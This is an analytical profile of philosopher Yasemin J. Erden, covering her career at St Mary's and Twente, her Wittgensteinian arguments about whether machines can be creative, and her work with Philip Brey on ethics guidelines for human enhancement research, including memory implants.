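# Yasemin J. Erden: career and work in philosophy, research ethics and AI ethics

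## Who is Yasemin J. Erden, and what posts has she held?

Yasemin J. Erden is a philosopher of mind, language and technology and an associate professor at the University of Twente in Enschede, the Netherlands. She researches minds and brains, including psychology and psychiatry, and technology, chiefly AI and neurotechnologies (devices that read from or act on the nervous system). This description comes from *Y.J. Erden*, her profile at 4TU.Ethics and Technology, the ethics centre that Twente shares with the universities of Delft, Eindhoven and Wageningen. Before moving to the Netherlands, she worked at St Mary's University, a small Catholic institution in Twickenham, south-west London, from 2011 or earlier until at least February 2018.

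In her early work on AI, Erden asked what people mean when they call a program creative, a question first about language and then about machines. She has been vice chair of the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), a British learned society founded in 1964. According to St Mary's University College's *Impact template (REF3a)*, she has also assessed proposals for the European Commission since 2012 as an expert in research ethics, the rules and review procedures that protect the people and animals affected by research.

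### Doctorate and first post

Erden has a doctorate, but her public profiles do not give its subject, date or awarding university, and they do not mention her earlier degrees. The only mention of her thesis is in the *Environment template (REF5)* that St Mary's University College wrote in 2013 for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the exercise in which British universities submit their research for grading. It lists Erden among the junior staff who hoped to publish their PhD theses.

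The earliest dated records of Erden's work are from spring 2008, and both concern AI. In March she gave a talk at Goldsmiths, University of London, titled "Computing, Language, and Philosophy: The Limits of AI Development". A few weeks later she presented a paper on a related question, *Could a Created Being ever be Creative?* (Erden, 2008), at the AISB convention in Aberdeen.

At St Mary's she began as a junior researcher in the Centre for Bioethics and Emerging Technologies, then became a full-time lecturer on the philosophy degree. The centre opened in 2008 to study the ethical and social aspects of biomedicine, nanotechnology and other new technologies, and it brought together philosophers, physicists, theologians, clinicians and medical lawyers. St Mary's University College gave 2011 as the year of her appointment but did not say which job began then. Its phrase "substantive appointment"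 suggests the lectureship. She certainly held that post by the summer of 2013, because the college hired its next philosopher, Stephen Rainey, after she had taken it up. Rainey later became one of her regular co-authors.

### St Mary's and the public lectures

The department she joined was small. St Mary's began as a teacher training college, had offered a philosophy degree only since 2004, and still earned most of its income from teaching undergraduates. The department's REF submission covered six philosophers, some of them part-time and four of them early in their careers. They described their common ground as interdisciplinary work and "public philosophy", by which they meant working through problems with the professionals, activists and others whom those problems concern, as well as explaining philosophical ideas to a wide audience.

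As a junior philosopher in a centre for emerging technologies, Erden evidently worked on whichever technologies came up, including some far from the philosophy of mind. In November 2011 she spoke in Skopje on the ethics and safety of polymer nanoparticles in food packaging, as part of a European research network in which she also helped to lead a group for young scientists. In January 2012 she gave a talk at the University of Namur in Belgium called "The myth of value-neutrality: Ethics, values, and design". That November she lectured for FiSH, a neighbourhood scheme that provides voluntary care for elderly residents. She also spoke at schools and local philosophy clubs and to computer science students at other universities. She co-organised symposia on computing and philosophy in York and Birmingham, and helped to bring a workshop on consciousness to St Mary's in 2013.

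The longest-lasting of these activities was a lecture series with the Royal Institute of Philosophy, which has promoted philosophy to the general public since the 1920s. The St Mary's philosophers started the series in 2011 and drew an average of about 50 people, from inside and outside the college. The second year's theme was dialogue. A St Mary's University College notice for spring 2013 lists three speakers and gives Erden as the contact. Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex, a leading figure in the philosophy of AI and cognitive science, spoke on 30 January about how far philosophy is, or ought to be, interdisciplinary. In March, Matthew Kieran of the University of Leeds drew on philosophy and psychology to ask whether envy comes with a creative life. Barry Dixon of the University of Cambridge gave the term's last talk in April, on the rules of dialogue that Plato conveys through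 Socrates. The talks were free, required no registration and were aimed at non-specialists.

In May 2017 the Royal Institute elected her to its council. St Mary's University's *Dr Yasemin J Erden elected to Royal Institute of Philosophy Council* (2017) attributed this to her "longstanding championing" of the lecture series. Employers' news items tend to be generous, but the explanation is plausible. The Institute's stated aims include providing opportunities in philosophy "for all classes and denominations, without any distinction whatsoever", and a free evening lecture in Twickenham is a direct way of doing that. Boden was also on the council, as were the philosophers Alexander Bird and Beth Lord.

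By February 2018 Erden was a senior lecturer. That month, St Mary's University's *Academic Made RSA Fellow and Appointed Vice Chair of AI Society* announced that she had become vice chair of the AISB and a fellow of the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a London society that works on social problems through education and collaboration. The fellowship is weaker evidence of academic standing than the vice-chairship, since the RSA had just under 30,000 fellows. She was to take part in the RSA's projects on AI.

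### The end of the philosophy programme

While Erden was at St Mary's, the university's management decided to close the philosophy degree. The British Philosophical Association tried to prevent the closure, and its president, Robert Stern, sent the university a letter signed by heads of philosophy from across the country and the president of the British Wittgenstein Society. The letter, which Independent Catholic News published in *Open Letter to St Mary's University in support of Philosophy programme*, praised the programme's discussion-based teaching, high student satisfaction and Royal Institute lectures. It also argued that applications to the programme were holding up better than the national trend, which was a fall of 5.0%. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a small programme can beat the national trend and still have very few students, and the letter didn't give the number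 of students.

Erden and her colleague Hannah Altorf gave their account of the programme's closure in "Difficult Women in Philosophy", published in the journal *Symposion* in November 2020. Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession, published long extracts in the post *Can Small, Non-Mainstream Philosophy Departments Flourish?* They say the trouble began with management's growing concern with league tables. By their account, managers pressed them for a year to explain the programme's low position. They wrote a six-page reply with a short summary, and the managers then cancelled every meeting scheduled to discuss it. A year later the university announced the closure, citing "numbers" without saying which.

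The article also makes a more general argument about doing philosophy "in the margin". Erden and Altorf hold that several disadvantages reinforce one another: an unfashionable approach to the subject, a foreign name, being a woman in the profession, and a post at a low-ranked university. Someone with all of these disadvantages cannot easily show which of them kept her from getting a grant or a publication. One funder, for instance, told them that their university's resources were insufficient, but did not explain what was lacking. They also object to modelling philosophy on science and prizing distance from one's own ideas, because they think a philosophical position is hard to detach from the person who develops it. They taught mostly students who were the first in their families to attend university, and asked them to work out what they thought and why.

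Erden and Altorf experienced the six-page reply and the cancelled meetings themselves, and there is no obvious reason to doubt their account of these events. The claim about compounding prejudice is an interpretation, and they concede that it is difficult to prove. They argue that the burden of proof should not fall on the person whose credibility is already in doubt. That may be fair as a matter of justice, but it does not establish what happened at St Mary's, and the extracts include no response from the managers.

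Erden had little time for research at St Mary's, which matters when reading her list of publications. She and Altorf officially had one day a week for it. The university cut this to half a day for one of them for a while, and in the last years the work of closing the programme took up even that time. Philosophy has since returned to St Mary's in another form. The university set up a professorship in the subject at the start of the 2025-26 academic year with money from Mark Bruce-Smith, a Catholic businessman, according to St Mary's University's *New Wolfgang Smith Chair in Philosophy established at St Mary’s University*.

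### The move to Twente

Erden moved to the Netherlands some time after February 2018, but the exact date is not public. She had probably gone by the end of 2020, because Daily Nous, writing about the article of November 2020, described both women as former members of St Mary's staff. Twente's research portal lists a talk she gave in London on 14 May 2019, *The philosopher as gadfly*, but this doesn't establish that she was at Twente by then, since academics often enter old work on a new employer's portal. She had used the same title at Oxford Brookes University in 2012. It refers to Socrates, who in Plato's *Apology* compares himself to a gadfly that keeps a sluggish horse awake, and Erden's subtitle applies the idea to science and technology.

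Erden's first post at Twente was as assistant professor, and she has since become associate professor. The dates of her appointment and promotion are not public. *AISB*, a page from the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), lists her as an assistant professor and as AISB's vice chair.

| Post or office | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher in bioethics, St Mary's | 2008 or later | St Mary's University College |
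| Lecturer in philosophy, St Mary's | probably 2011; by summer 2013 at the latest | St Mary's University College |
| Council member, Royal Institute of Philosophy | May 2017 | St Mary's University |
| Senior lecturer in philosophy, St Mary's | by February 2018 | St Mary's University |
| Fellow, Royal Society of Arts | February 2018 | St Mary's University |
| Assistant professor, Twente | after February 2018 | EurAI |
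| Associate professor, Twente | after the assistant professorship | 4TU.Ethics and Technology |

Pages like these go out of date, and EurAI's still gives her former title. The evidence that she is still at Twente is reasonably good, since the university lists journal articles by her from February and March 2025. It is less certain that she is still on the Royal Institute's council. The 4TU profile lists her on both that council and the AISB committee, but it is undated, and eight or nine years would be a long time to serve on a council. The latest confirmation of her Royal Society of Arts fellowship is the 2018 announcement.

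Few public sources document what she teaches at Twente or whom she supervises. Her staff page includes Rosalie Waelen's 2023 doctoral thesis, *The power of computer vision*, but does not specify Erden's role in it. She has also worked for some years with F. van der Weij on brain implants meant to restore or support memory. Van der Weij gave a talk on the subject in 2022, to which Erden contributed, and the two published a joint article in 2025.

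The philosophy section at Twente, a technical university, works on more than the ethics of engineering. The *Department Members* page on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists recent work on logic, the nature of norms and "conceptual engineering", which involves identifying defective concepts and repairing them. Older entries include a critique of human enhancement by Ciano Aydin that draws on Nietzsche, and a study by Peter-Paul Verbeek and colleagues of the role of instruments in scientific work. Michel Bourban, another member of the section, describes his field on PhilPeople as environmental ethics, with a project on justice in the shift to new energy technologies.

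A philosopher of mind and language clearly belongs in such company, because engineers and doctors now describe devices with words like "memory", "autonomy" and "intelligence", and somebody has to ask whether these words still mean what they did when they applied only to people. Erden's colleagues would not all approach this question in the same way. Conceptual engineers want to improve our concepts, whereas Wittgenstein, on whom Erden has drawn since her earliest papers, thought that philosophy should describe how we use words without trying to change it. Both approaches need a close account of what people are doing when they say that a machine remembers or decides. Her collaborations at Twente pursue similar questions. She has written with Philip Brey on the ethics of human enhancement, and she contributed to a talk that Federico Boem gave in 2022 on gatekeeping in scientific publishing.

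She has also continued her public work. In 2024 she published "Is it Ever Right to Lie?" in *Think*, the Royal Institute's journal for general readers. The article uses an everyday moral question to introduce readers to the philosophy of mind.

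## How did a Wittgenstein scholar come to write about AI?

Erden came to AI through the word "creative". At the AISB convention in Aberdeen on 1–4 April 2008, she asked whether a being made by people could ever be creative, and approached the question by looking at how people use the word. The journal *Minds and Machines* published a later version of the paper in 2010, in which she thanked the people at the convention for accepting a philosopher into their conference.

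Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian-born philosopher who taught at Cambridge, has links to AI that make Erden's route less surprising. He wrote several passages on whether a machine could think, and Alan Turing studied with him at Cambridge in 1939. Another of Wittgenstein's students, Margaret Masterman, went on to do early work on machine translation. Some of AI's fiercest critics, including Hubert Dreyfus and the Wittgenstein commentator Peter Hacker, have also claimed him as an ally. Bozenhard recounts this history in *Criss-Crossing Creativity*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that covers much of the same ground as Erden's paper but reaches a different conclusion.

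### Fitting a rule and following it

Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, such as greeting a neighbour or ordering lunch. He called these activities language-games. Participants can tell a proper move from a mistake, usually without being able to state the rules. They can also tell someone who follows the rules from someone whose behaviour happens to fit them.

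Bozenhard gives the example of a German tourist in Paris who speaks no French but has picked up some phrases by ear. The phrases are correct French, but the tourist isn't following the rules of French, because he has no idea what he is saying and couldn't hold a conversation. Suppose he joins two of his phrases together, and Parisians who overhear him find the result poetic. Bozenhard thinks we would not call him creative, except figuratively.

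Wittgenstein rejected explanations that would trace the tourist's failing to something missing from his mind, such as a feeling of understanding. He imagined a woman who reads an unfamiliar text while a poison gives her the sensation of reciting it from memory. She is still reading, despite the sensation. On Bozenhard's interpretation, the test is whether someone can take part competently in the practice. So a follower of Wittgenstein who doubts that machines are creative needs to do more than say that they have no inner life.

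### The argument of the Aberdeen paper

Erden thinks creativity matters to AI because it lets people develop beyond carrying out simple primary functions. Anyone who wants to build autonomous machines will therefore have to ask whether the machines could be creative. Erden begins by criticising attempts to answer this question by listing what creativity requires and checking whether a machine has it.

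Attempts to define creativity usually list features like novelty, value and agency. Bozenhard's counterexample is a pleasant daydream. It can be new, valued by the dreamer and partly under the dreamer's control, yet nobody would call every such daydream creative. People still use the word without much trouble, just as they use "game" without a definition that covers chess, football and patience. Wittgenstein said the members of such a group share a "family resemblance", meaning that they are alike in various overlapping ways but have no single feature in common. Erden is sceptical of strict definitions but, as Bozenhard notes, she does not go as far as calling creativity a family-resemblance concept.

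Erden grants that some computer programs appear creative, but she argues that people who call these programmed acts creative "in our terms" have misunderstood how the word works. The example of the tourist suggests why. A program that carries out a composer's instructions may produce music that fits the rules of harmony, but the composer is responsible for that fit, and nothing the program does amounts to taking part in music.

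She concludes that creativity can't be replicated, and that replicating human beings is therefore not the best way forward for creative AI. This still leaves room for machines to do something valuable without copying people. Bozenhard credits her with suggesting, much as he does, that we might think about an AI's creativity in terms suited to AI. He speculates that a machine with many bodies and no fear of injury might well have something like science but might have no use for art.

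The first two steps are hard to combine, because if creativity has no definitive criteria, it is not obvious how Erden can rule out programs so firmly. She could reply that people often recognise a misuse of a word without having a definition, as when they see that a teapot isn't a game. But that reply works best for clear cases, and Bozenhard argues that "creative" is a vague word with many borderline ones. A program whose output impresses musicians looks more like a borderline case than a clear one.

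The suggestion about AI's own terms also has a problem. If what machines do is so different from human creativity that the ordinary word misdescribes it, someone has to explain why we should still call it "creativity".

### Boden's alternative

Margaret Boden, who lectured at St Mary's in 2013, spent decades on the same subject but took a different approach. She defined creativity as the ability to produce ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable, a definition that Pearson, Dennis and Cheong take up in *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026). An idea may be new to the person who has it or new in history. It may surprise us because it combines familiar ideas that nobody had put together, or because it explores what an existing style of thought allows, as when a composer finds an unexpected modulation within tonal harmony. The most radical kind of creativity changes the style itself,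 so that people can think things they could not have thought before.

This account appeals to AI researchers because it describes processes. They can try to write a program that combines, explores or transforms ideas, and see how well it works. Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* recalls that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, from which people often date the birth of AI, already mentioned creativity, invention and discovery as key aims. It adds that many otherwise hard-headed scientists deny that a computer could "really" be creative, even if its performance matched the best human examples.

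Erden's position resembles that denial, but she and Boden are closer than they seem. Boden came to say that creativity has no hard-and-fast definition, and Pearson and colleagues point out that she even described the vocabulary of creativity as a language-game with many overlapping and competing definitions. She also wrote of AI's creativity as "apparent". Erden and Boden disagree mainly about which question is worth asking. Boden wanted to know which processes produce new ideas and what programs can teach us about them, and could set aside whether a program is "really" creative. Erden treats that as the central question because she thinks a careless answer will mislead the people who build the machines.

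### Systems that learn

The phrase "programmed act" fits much of the AI that philosophers discussed in the twentieth century. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov using rules and evaluations that its engineers had formalised. A learning system instead extracts patterns from data, and its programmers often cannot say what rules it follows or predict what it will produce. If Erden's argument requires someone to have specified the act in advance, it does not apply to learning systems.

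But a stronger version of the argument does not mention programmers. Hacker maintains that however a machine came to act in accord with a rule, it cannot be following the rule. In his view, we credit someone with following a rule only if they can do things like justify what they did, correct their own mistakes by reference to the rule, or teach it to others. A trained network might seem to be like the tourist, but with far more phrases.

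Bozenhard answers that many people would fail Hacker's test. A fluent speaker may use the past perfect correctly and have no idea how to explain it, and Wittgenstein mentioned calculating prodigies who get the right answer but cannot say how. Bozenhard proposes a less demanding test, under which a machine follows the rules of a practice if it reliably makes meaningful contributions to it, with some autonomy and enough flexibility to respond to what is relevant at the time.

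One objection is that a trained network may still have learned the wrong rule. In an old story, a network meant to recognise tanks learned to recognise cloudy days instead, because all the photographs of tanks were taken on a cloudy day. Bozenhard replies with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly until he passes 1,000, when he writes 1,004 and 1,008. Until then, his teacher could not have noticed that anything was wrong. We have also seen other people's performance in only a limited number of cases, but we do not conclude that they cannot follow rules.

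Bozenhard was writing when ChatGPT was new, and judged that language models could take part in human language-games only in a limited way, because they were unreliable and made silly mistakes. These limits have since eased considerably. Current models routinely explain their answers, find errors in their own work and teach grammar, which covers much of what Hacker thought a machine could not do. Hacker also argues that machines are not alive, which would exclude them whatever they did. That argument does not depend on programming or performance, but it needs some support from the way people actually talk.

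### Is the word changing?

An argument based on how people use a word holds only while they use it that way. The English noun "creativity" seems to date only from 1875, when Adolphus William Ward used it about Shakespeare's poetry, and for much of European history people credited new ideas to gods rather than poets. If the use of "creative" could shift from gods to human beings, it could presumably shift again.

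Pearson and colleagues think this is happening. They counted how often "creative AI" occurred in Google's collection of digitised books and in a large collection of online news, and compared it with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". Use of "creative AI" rose sharply in books from about 2017, and also rose in the news. They conclude that philosophers can no longer appeal to ordinary usage to show that creativity requires conscious intention.

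The counts are weak evidence for that. Pearson and colleagues admit that some writers may have been denying that AI is creative, or discussing the matter neutrally. "Creative AI" may also just mean AI for use in creative work, as "creative software" means programs for designers, whereas a "creative musician" is a musician who is creative. Both charts end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they miss the period in which most people first used a generative system.

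Other evidence points towards a more cautious view. Pearson and colleagues cite a survey by Caterina Moruzzi (2022) in which people rated artificial agents well below humans for both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to go together. That is roughly what one would expect if people still used the word in its older sense. It also fits the philosophers Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes's argument that to call people creative is to praise them, and that praise makes sense only for someone responsible for what they did. They think it would be nonsense to call a sunset creative.

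Pearson and colleagues want to keep what is right in this but drop the requirement of intention. On their account, calling something creative means inferring that it has the ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. If you knock over some paint and it makes a beautiful picture, you haven't shown that ability. A person's stated intentions are good evidence of it, but for a machine, other evidence is enough, such as a long record of success.

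A mathematical result from October 2026 is a hard test for all these views. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for the proof-checking software Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so in practice nobody should expect a fast way to do it. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

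This is a very clear case of creativity by Boden's definition. It also refutes the objection, which goes back to Ada Lovelace in the nineteenth century, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do, since nobody knew how to prove the conjecture. Erden's claim is harder to refute. She had already granted that programs can appear creative, and her claim is about the meaning of a word. A more impressive result from a machine doesn't make that claim false, just as a better accidental line wouldn't make the tourist a French poet.

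The comparison with the tourist is much less convincing here, however. He got lucky with two phrases, but luck is a poor explanation for a long proof that has to satisfy the standards of mathematics at every step. Moshkovitz's judgement also matters, because for a follower of Wittgenstein, how experts describe such a result is evidence of what the words now mean. One expert's remark doesn't establish a usage, and mathematicians do say that a proof "introduces" an idea without crediting the proof for it. But if mathematicians keep talking this way about AI systems, and understand one another when they do, Erden's 2008 verdict will describe how people used to speak.

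One can doubt that machines are creative without relying on how people use words. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that production according to rules can be creative, but only where there is an agent, and argues that the rules of generative AI model some functions of agency without producing agency. This position can hold even if people change how they talk, whereas Erden's cannot easily do so. However, it requires a theory of agency, which is the kind of theory Erden's approach was meant to avoid.

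Her practical conclusion has held up less well than her conceptual one. Language models learn by imitating an enormous amount of human writing, and this has taken AI much further than one would expect from her warning against replication. But that success does not show that the models have acquired human creativity.

### Similes and speakers

Four years after Aberdeen, Erden published *Wittgenstein on simile as the "best thing" in philosophy* (2012), a paper on how Wittgenstein's use of literary techniques affected his conception of philosophy. She took seriously his remarks that philosophy ought to be written as one "writes a poem" and that simile is the best thing in philosophy. She drew on the Skinner manuscripts, which were then newly discovered and unpublished.

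The paper helps to explain how she approaches AI, though AI is not its subject. A simile compares two things without claiming that they are the same. Much of the trouble with words like "creative", "memory" and "intelligence" begins when people forget that they were used as comparisons. A program may resemble a composer in several interesting ways, and someone who remembers that this is only a resemblance is less likely to be misled.

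Erden returned to figurative language at the AISB's 2015 convention. In *Metaphor and understanding me*, she argues that words can be meaningful even if no speaker meant anything by them, but that we find meaning in them, especially in metaphors, by expecting there to be a speaker. These claims seem to conflict. She resolves this by arguing that we can learn something from a successful metaphor about the expectations of the person who understands it. This helps explain why programs appear creative, which the creativity paper lacked an explanation for. The Parisians, for example, heard poetry in the tourist's phrases because they assumed he meant something by them.

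### Working among AI researchers

The AISB became the main setting for Erden's work with people in AI. A special issue collected some of the papers from the society's 2011 computing and philosophy workshop at York, along with others that came in later. Its editorial, *Computational creativity intelligence and autonomy*, described these three ideas as fundamental to the notion of what it is to be human, which is close to the Aberdeen paper's starting point. In July 2012 she and Stephen Rainey had a paper, "Turing and the Real Girl", at the Birmingham convention. It appears in the contents list of AISB's *38th Annual Convention of the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) directly before a paper by Mohammad Majid al-Rifaie and Mark Bishop on weak and strong computational creativity.

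The following year, the society and the bioethics centre at St Mary's organised a one-day workshop in Twickenham, "The Emergence of Consciousness", on 9 May 2013. St Mary's University's *Conference on Consciousness to be Held at University College* listed the questions for the day, which included what people mean by consciousness, how it emerged, and whether there is a continuum between having it and lacking it. The speakers included Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and Steve Torrance of the University of Sussex. The first question is the kind Erden had asked about creativity. Answering the other two requires evidence from biology and archaeology as well as attention to words.

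She joined the AISB's committee in 2014 and was its workshop officer before becoming vice chair in 2018. She also helped shape the AISB's programme. In the preface to a 2015 symposium on figurative language and computation, the AISB organisers thanked Bishop and Erden for entrusting them with an event in a series in which the two had "played leading roles". The symposium's topics included whether the notion of computation might itself be irreducibly metaphorical.

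Erden also took her questions about words to a larger audience in 2013, when the BBC interviewed her for Radio 4's *Today* programme and BBC World News. The interviews were about CAPTCHAs, the puzzles, often made of distorted letters, that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A software company had announced that its algorithms could solve CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others with a success rate of up to 90%. Some people went further and said the technology could pass the Turing test or would lead to more capable AI in general.

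Erden replied that a CAPTCHA is a reverse Turing test, St Mary's University reported in *St Mary's Academic on BBC Radio 4 and BBC World News*. In Turing's test a machine tries to convince a human judge that it is human, whereas the judge in a CAPTCHA is a computer, which is far easier to fool. Passing a CAPTCHA is therefore poor evidence that a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Erden also pointed out that the company had refused to disclose full details of its algorithm and results, and she saw little reason to accept the larger claims without further evidence, including peer-reviewed research.

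St Mary's did not name the company, but the wording of the claim matches an October 2013 announcement by Vicarious, a Californian start-up. Researchers at Vicarious published their method in the journal *Science* in 2017. Their system solved about two-thirds of the Google puzzles they tried and a little over half of those from Yahoo and PayPal. These rates are well short of 90%, but more than enough to make a CAPTCHA useless. The puzzles may have changed since the announcement, so the lower figures don't prove the original claim false. But outsiders had to wait four years for a paper they could check, and Erden was right to ask for one.

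Her suggestions for replacing the distorted letters have aged less well, because any current chatbot can do the tasks she proposed. She said websites could ask visitors to put the food products into a shopping basket, do a simple sum, or say what colour grass is.

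## What has she done in research ethics and ethics guidance?

Erden has assessed research proposals for the European Commission since 2012, but most of her documented work in research ethics dates from after her move to Twente. No public document gives a title or dates for a research ethics role at St Mary's. Under its terms of reference for 2025-26, the university's ethics sub-committee considers and can approve research proposals involving human participants or human data, and oversees the university's ethical guidelines. Jamie North became its chair and Matthew James its deputy chair in September 2018, according to St Mary's University's *Membership and Terms of Reference* (2020), and James chairs it now.

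Apart from the Commission's reviews, public sources don't name any ethics board that Erden has advised. In *Ethical Guidance for Research with a Potential for Human Enhancement*, however, Erden and Brey (2021) suggest how an ethicist should advise an EU-funded project. The team brings in the ethicist while it is still writing its proposal. The ethicist asks the researchers what they plan to do and looks for ethical problems. Once the project starts, they make a fuller assessment together and agree on changes to the design. They then check from time to time whether the changes are working, revise them if necessary, and keep a record. Erden and Brey make the whole consortium, not just the ethicist, responsible for carrying out the changes. Belonging to the team lets the adviser hear about problems early, but a weakness of the arrangement is that they may find it awkward to tell colleagues that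 their project should stop.

### SIENNA

This advice grew out of SIENNA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of human enhancement, AI and robotics, and human genomics. Brey, a professor of philosophy at Twente, coordinated the €4.0 million project from 2017 to 2021, according to the profile *Philip Brey* from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that follows emerging science.

Assessing a technology early is useful because developers can still change it, but nobody yet knows how people will use it. *Generalised methodology for ethical assessment of emerging technologies* (Brey, King and colleagues, 2021) sets out seven steps for dealing with this problem. Ethicists first decide what they are assessing and why. They then separate three levels: the technology in general, the products that developers make with it, and how particular people use those products. For example, an ethicist might have no objection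 to powered exoskeletons in general, but worry about the safety of one model and object strongly to a warehouse that makes its staff wear them.

The next two steps are to describe the technology, including how it may develop, and to identify the people it affects and its likely social, economic and environmental effects. The ethicists then look for ethical issues, using published literature, checklists, expert consultation and structured ways of imagining possible futures. They analyse these issues and, in an optional last step, evaluate them and recommend what to do.

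Brey and colleagues tried the method on SIENNA's own three fields and on self-driving cars. These trials show that its designers can use it, but not that it predicts problems better than a simpler method would. Testing that would take years. Because the last step is optional, a team can finish with a long list of issues and no view about any of them.

Brey led the work on the method, and Erden was one of nine other contributors. She also wrote a chapter with Brey and Amal Matar of Uppsala University for *Methods for translating ethical analysis into instruments*, a companion report by Brey, Dainow and colleagues.

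### Guidelines for human enhancement

Erden had a much larger part in SIENNA's guidelines for human enhancement, as a principal author with Brey. *Ethics guidelines for human enhancement R&D* (Erden and Brey, 2022) presents the guidelines in *Science*. Erden and Brey's longer 2021 guidance adapts them for applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme.

The Ethics Blog from Uppsala University pointed out during the project that very few of the researchers and engineers whose work can enhance people would call themselves enhancers. So guidelines for "enhancement researchers" would reach hardly anyone. Erden and Brey therefore ask researchers whether any part of their project aims to raise human abilities beyond typical levels, and whether anyone could use the results for that purpose without much further development. A team working on a cochlear implant for deaf people has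 to answer yes if a change of settings would let users hear sounds beyond the human range.

This guidance depends on what counts as enhancement, and it is less secure on that point. Erden and Brey define enhancement as improving human performance beyond "normal" functioning through an intervention in or on the body, whereas therapy restores normal functioning. They exclude coffee and night goggles as familiar aids, even though coffee is a drug that people take to concentrate. Yet they list vaccines among the enhancements that prolong life, while also counting disease prevention as part of medicine. Erden's doubts about strict definitions of creativity seem to apply here too. The guidance works better where she and Brey rely on the features that make an intervention risky, whether or not it is called enhancement. They want the most care taken with interventions that are irreversible, sit inside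 the body, have long-lasting effects, depend on updates or threaten privacy.

Erden and Brey consider it unethical to damage healthy tissue without medical need, and probably unethical to expose volunteers to significant risks without a clear medical benefit. They also describe genetic enhancement as illegal under the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on biomedicine. However, the treaty binds only states that have ratified it, and some EU members have not.

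Researchers whose projects pass this stage must think about the autonomy of future users. An enhancement should not weaken people's ability to reason, narrow their emotions or disrupt their sense of being the same person over time. Erden and Brey give the example of suppressing empathy and conscience to make police officers or soldiers more dispassionate. The University of Twente's *Technologies to improve human performance raise ethical concerns* (2022) gives a more everyday one. People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder may accept mood swings or anxiety because amphetamine controls their symptoms. Healthy people who take it to concentrate run similar risks without an illness to justify them.

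Erden and Brey are strictest about settings where people cannot easily refuse enhancement. They advise against developing any internal or irreversible enhancement for workplaces, education or the military, because people will come under pressure to have such enhancements once they become normal there. They would consider enhancements for children only after adults had widely accepted them and studies had shown clear benefits and minimal risks. They also ask researchers to assess the effects on society, including discrimination against people with or without enhancements, and to consider how everyone could get access to enhancements of abilities as useful as memory.

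Erden and Brey's safety requirements are circular. They want extensive empirical studies of risky enhancements, but concede that researchers may struggle to get ethics approval for them, since healthy volunteers have no illness whose treatment could justify the risk. In practice this would come close to a ban on new internal enhancements, except for those that developers first test as treatments. The question about unintended uses may therefore matter more than all the rules for projects that openly aim at enhancement.

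### Who could enforce them?

Funding is the main means of enforcement. Erden and Brey warn applicants that a project that includes one of the basic prohibited practices "will not be eligible for funding" if they cannot modify it. A Commission official reviewed the document, but according to a disclaimer the views in it are the authors' own, so its effect depends heavily on how the Commission's ethics reviewers use it.

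A company that pays for its own research can ignore the guidance altogether, which is a serious gap. In an interview for *Ethical Debate over Research on Enhancement of Brain Function* (Kusterbeck, 2024), the neurosurgeon Sharona Ben-haim said that there are already clearly defined efforts in industry to offer healthy people surgery for cognitive enhancement in the longer term.

American ethics boards could not enforce all of it either. Kusterbeck reports that under federal regulations, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. One expert gave discrimination against unenhanced people as an example. Erden and Brey ask researchers to consider such effects. The American rule has some merit, since these boards exist to protect the volunteers in a study and have no special ability to predict what society will do with a discovery. The broader assessment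 suits funders better, because they already have to decide which kinds of research deserve public money.

SIENNA also recommended an international expert body to oversee the ethical, social and regulatory aspects of enhancement, according to The Embassy of Good Science's *Methods for promoting ethics for human enhancement*. Such a body could influence private companies only if governments gave it some authority over them or if the companies valued its approval.

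### The memory implant

In a 2023 article in *Artificial Organs*, Erden and Brey applied their guidelines to the hippocampal cognitive prosthesis, an experimental implant meant to support memory. The hippocampus is a part of the brain that people need to form new memories of facts and events. Electrodes record the activity of cells in one region of the hippocampus, a computer model fitted to the patient calculates what signals should follow, and the implant stimulates the next region in a matching pattern.

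*Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence so far. In the first human trial, eight patients with epilepsy or brain injury did about 35% better on a task in which they saw an item and had to pick it out again after a delay. The result is encouraging, but the trial was very small and did not test the device on people with Alzheimer's disease, one of the conditions its developers intend it for.

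The implant is a good test of the guidelines because it is on the border between therapy and enhancement. USC ITEMS's *Hippocampal Prosthesis*, a research group's page about the device, describes it as a means of "restoring or enhancing memory functions". Brain surgery may be worth the risk for a patient with severe memory loss, but a healthy person would have much less to gain. The implant also has nearly every feature that Erden and Brey treat as a warning sign. It is inside the brain, removing it would require more surgery, and its model of the user's brain would need adjusting over time. If a company owned the software, users could depend on its licence for part of their memory, a problem that Erden and Brey want developers to address in advance. The implant would also be expensive, so it could widen the inequalities that their guidelines are meant to prevent.

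The article drew a letter to the journal, "Ethical considerations of cognitive enhancement technologies". Its subtitle, "Expanding the discussion on hippocampal cognitive prostheses", suggests that the writers were more interested in broadening the debate than in refuting Erden and Brey. Erden and Brey published a reply in December 2024, which the University of Twente lists as two pages long. Mo and colleagues, citing that reply and a later article by Erden, credit her and Brey with six principles for cognitive enhancement. One seems to be that nobody's job should depend on being enhanced. The others concern genuine well-being, informed consent, justice, autonomy and social responsibility. If this summary is accurate, the rule about jobs is stricter than the 2021 guidance, which left room for workplace enhancements that were both external and reversible, as long as developers assessed and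 reduced the risk of coercion.

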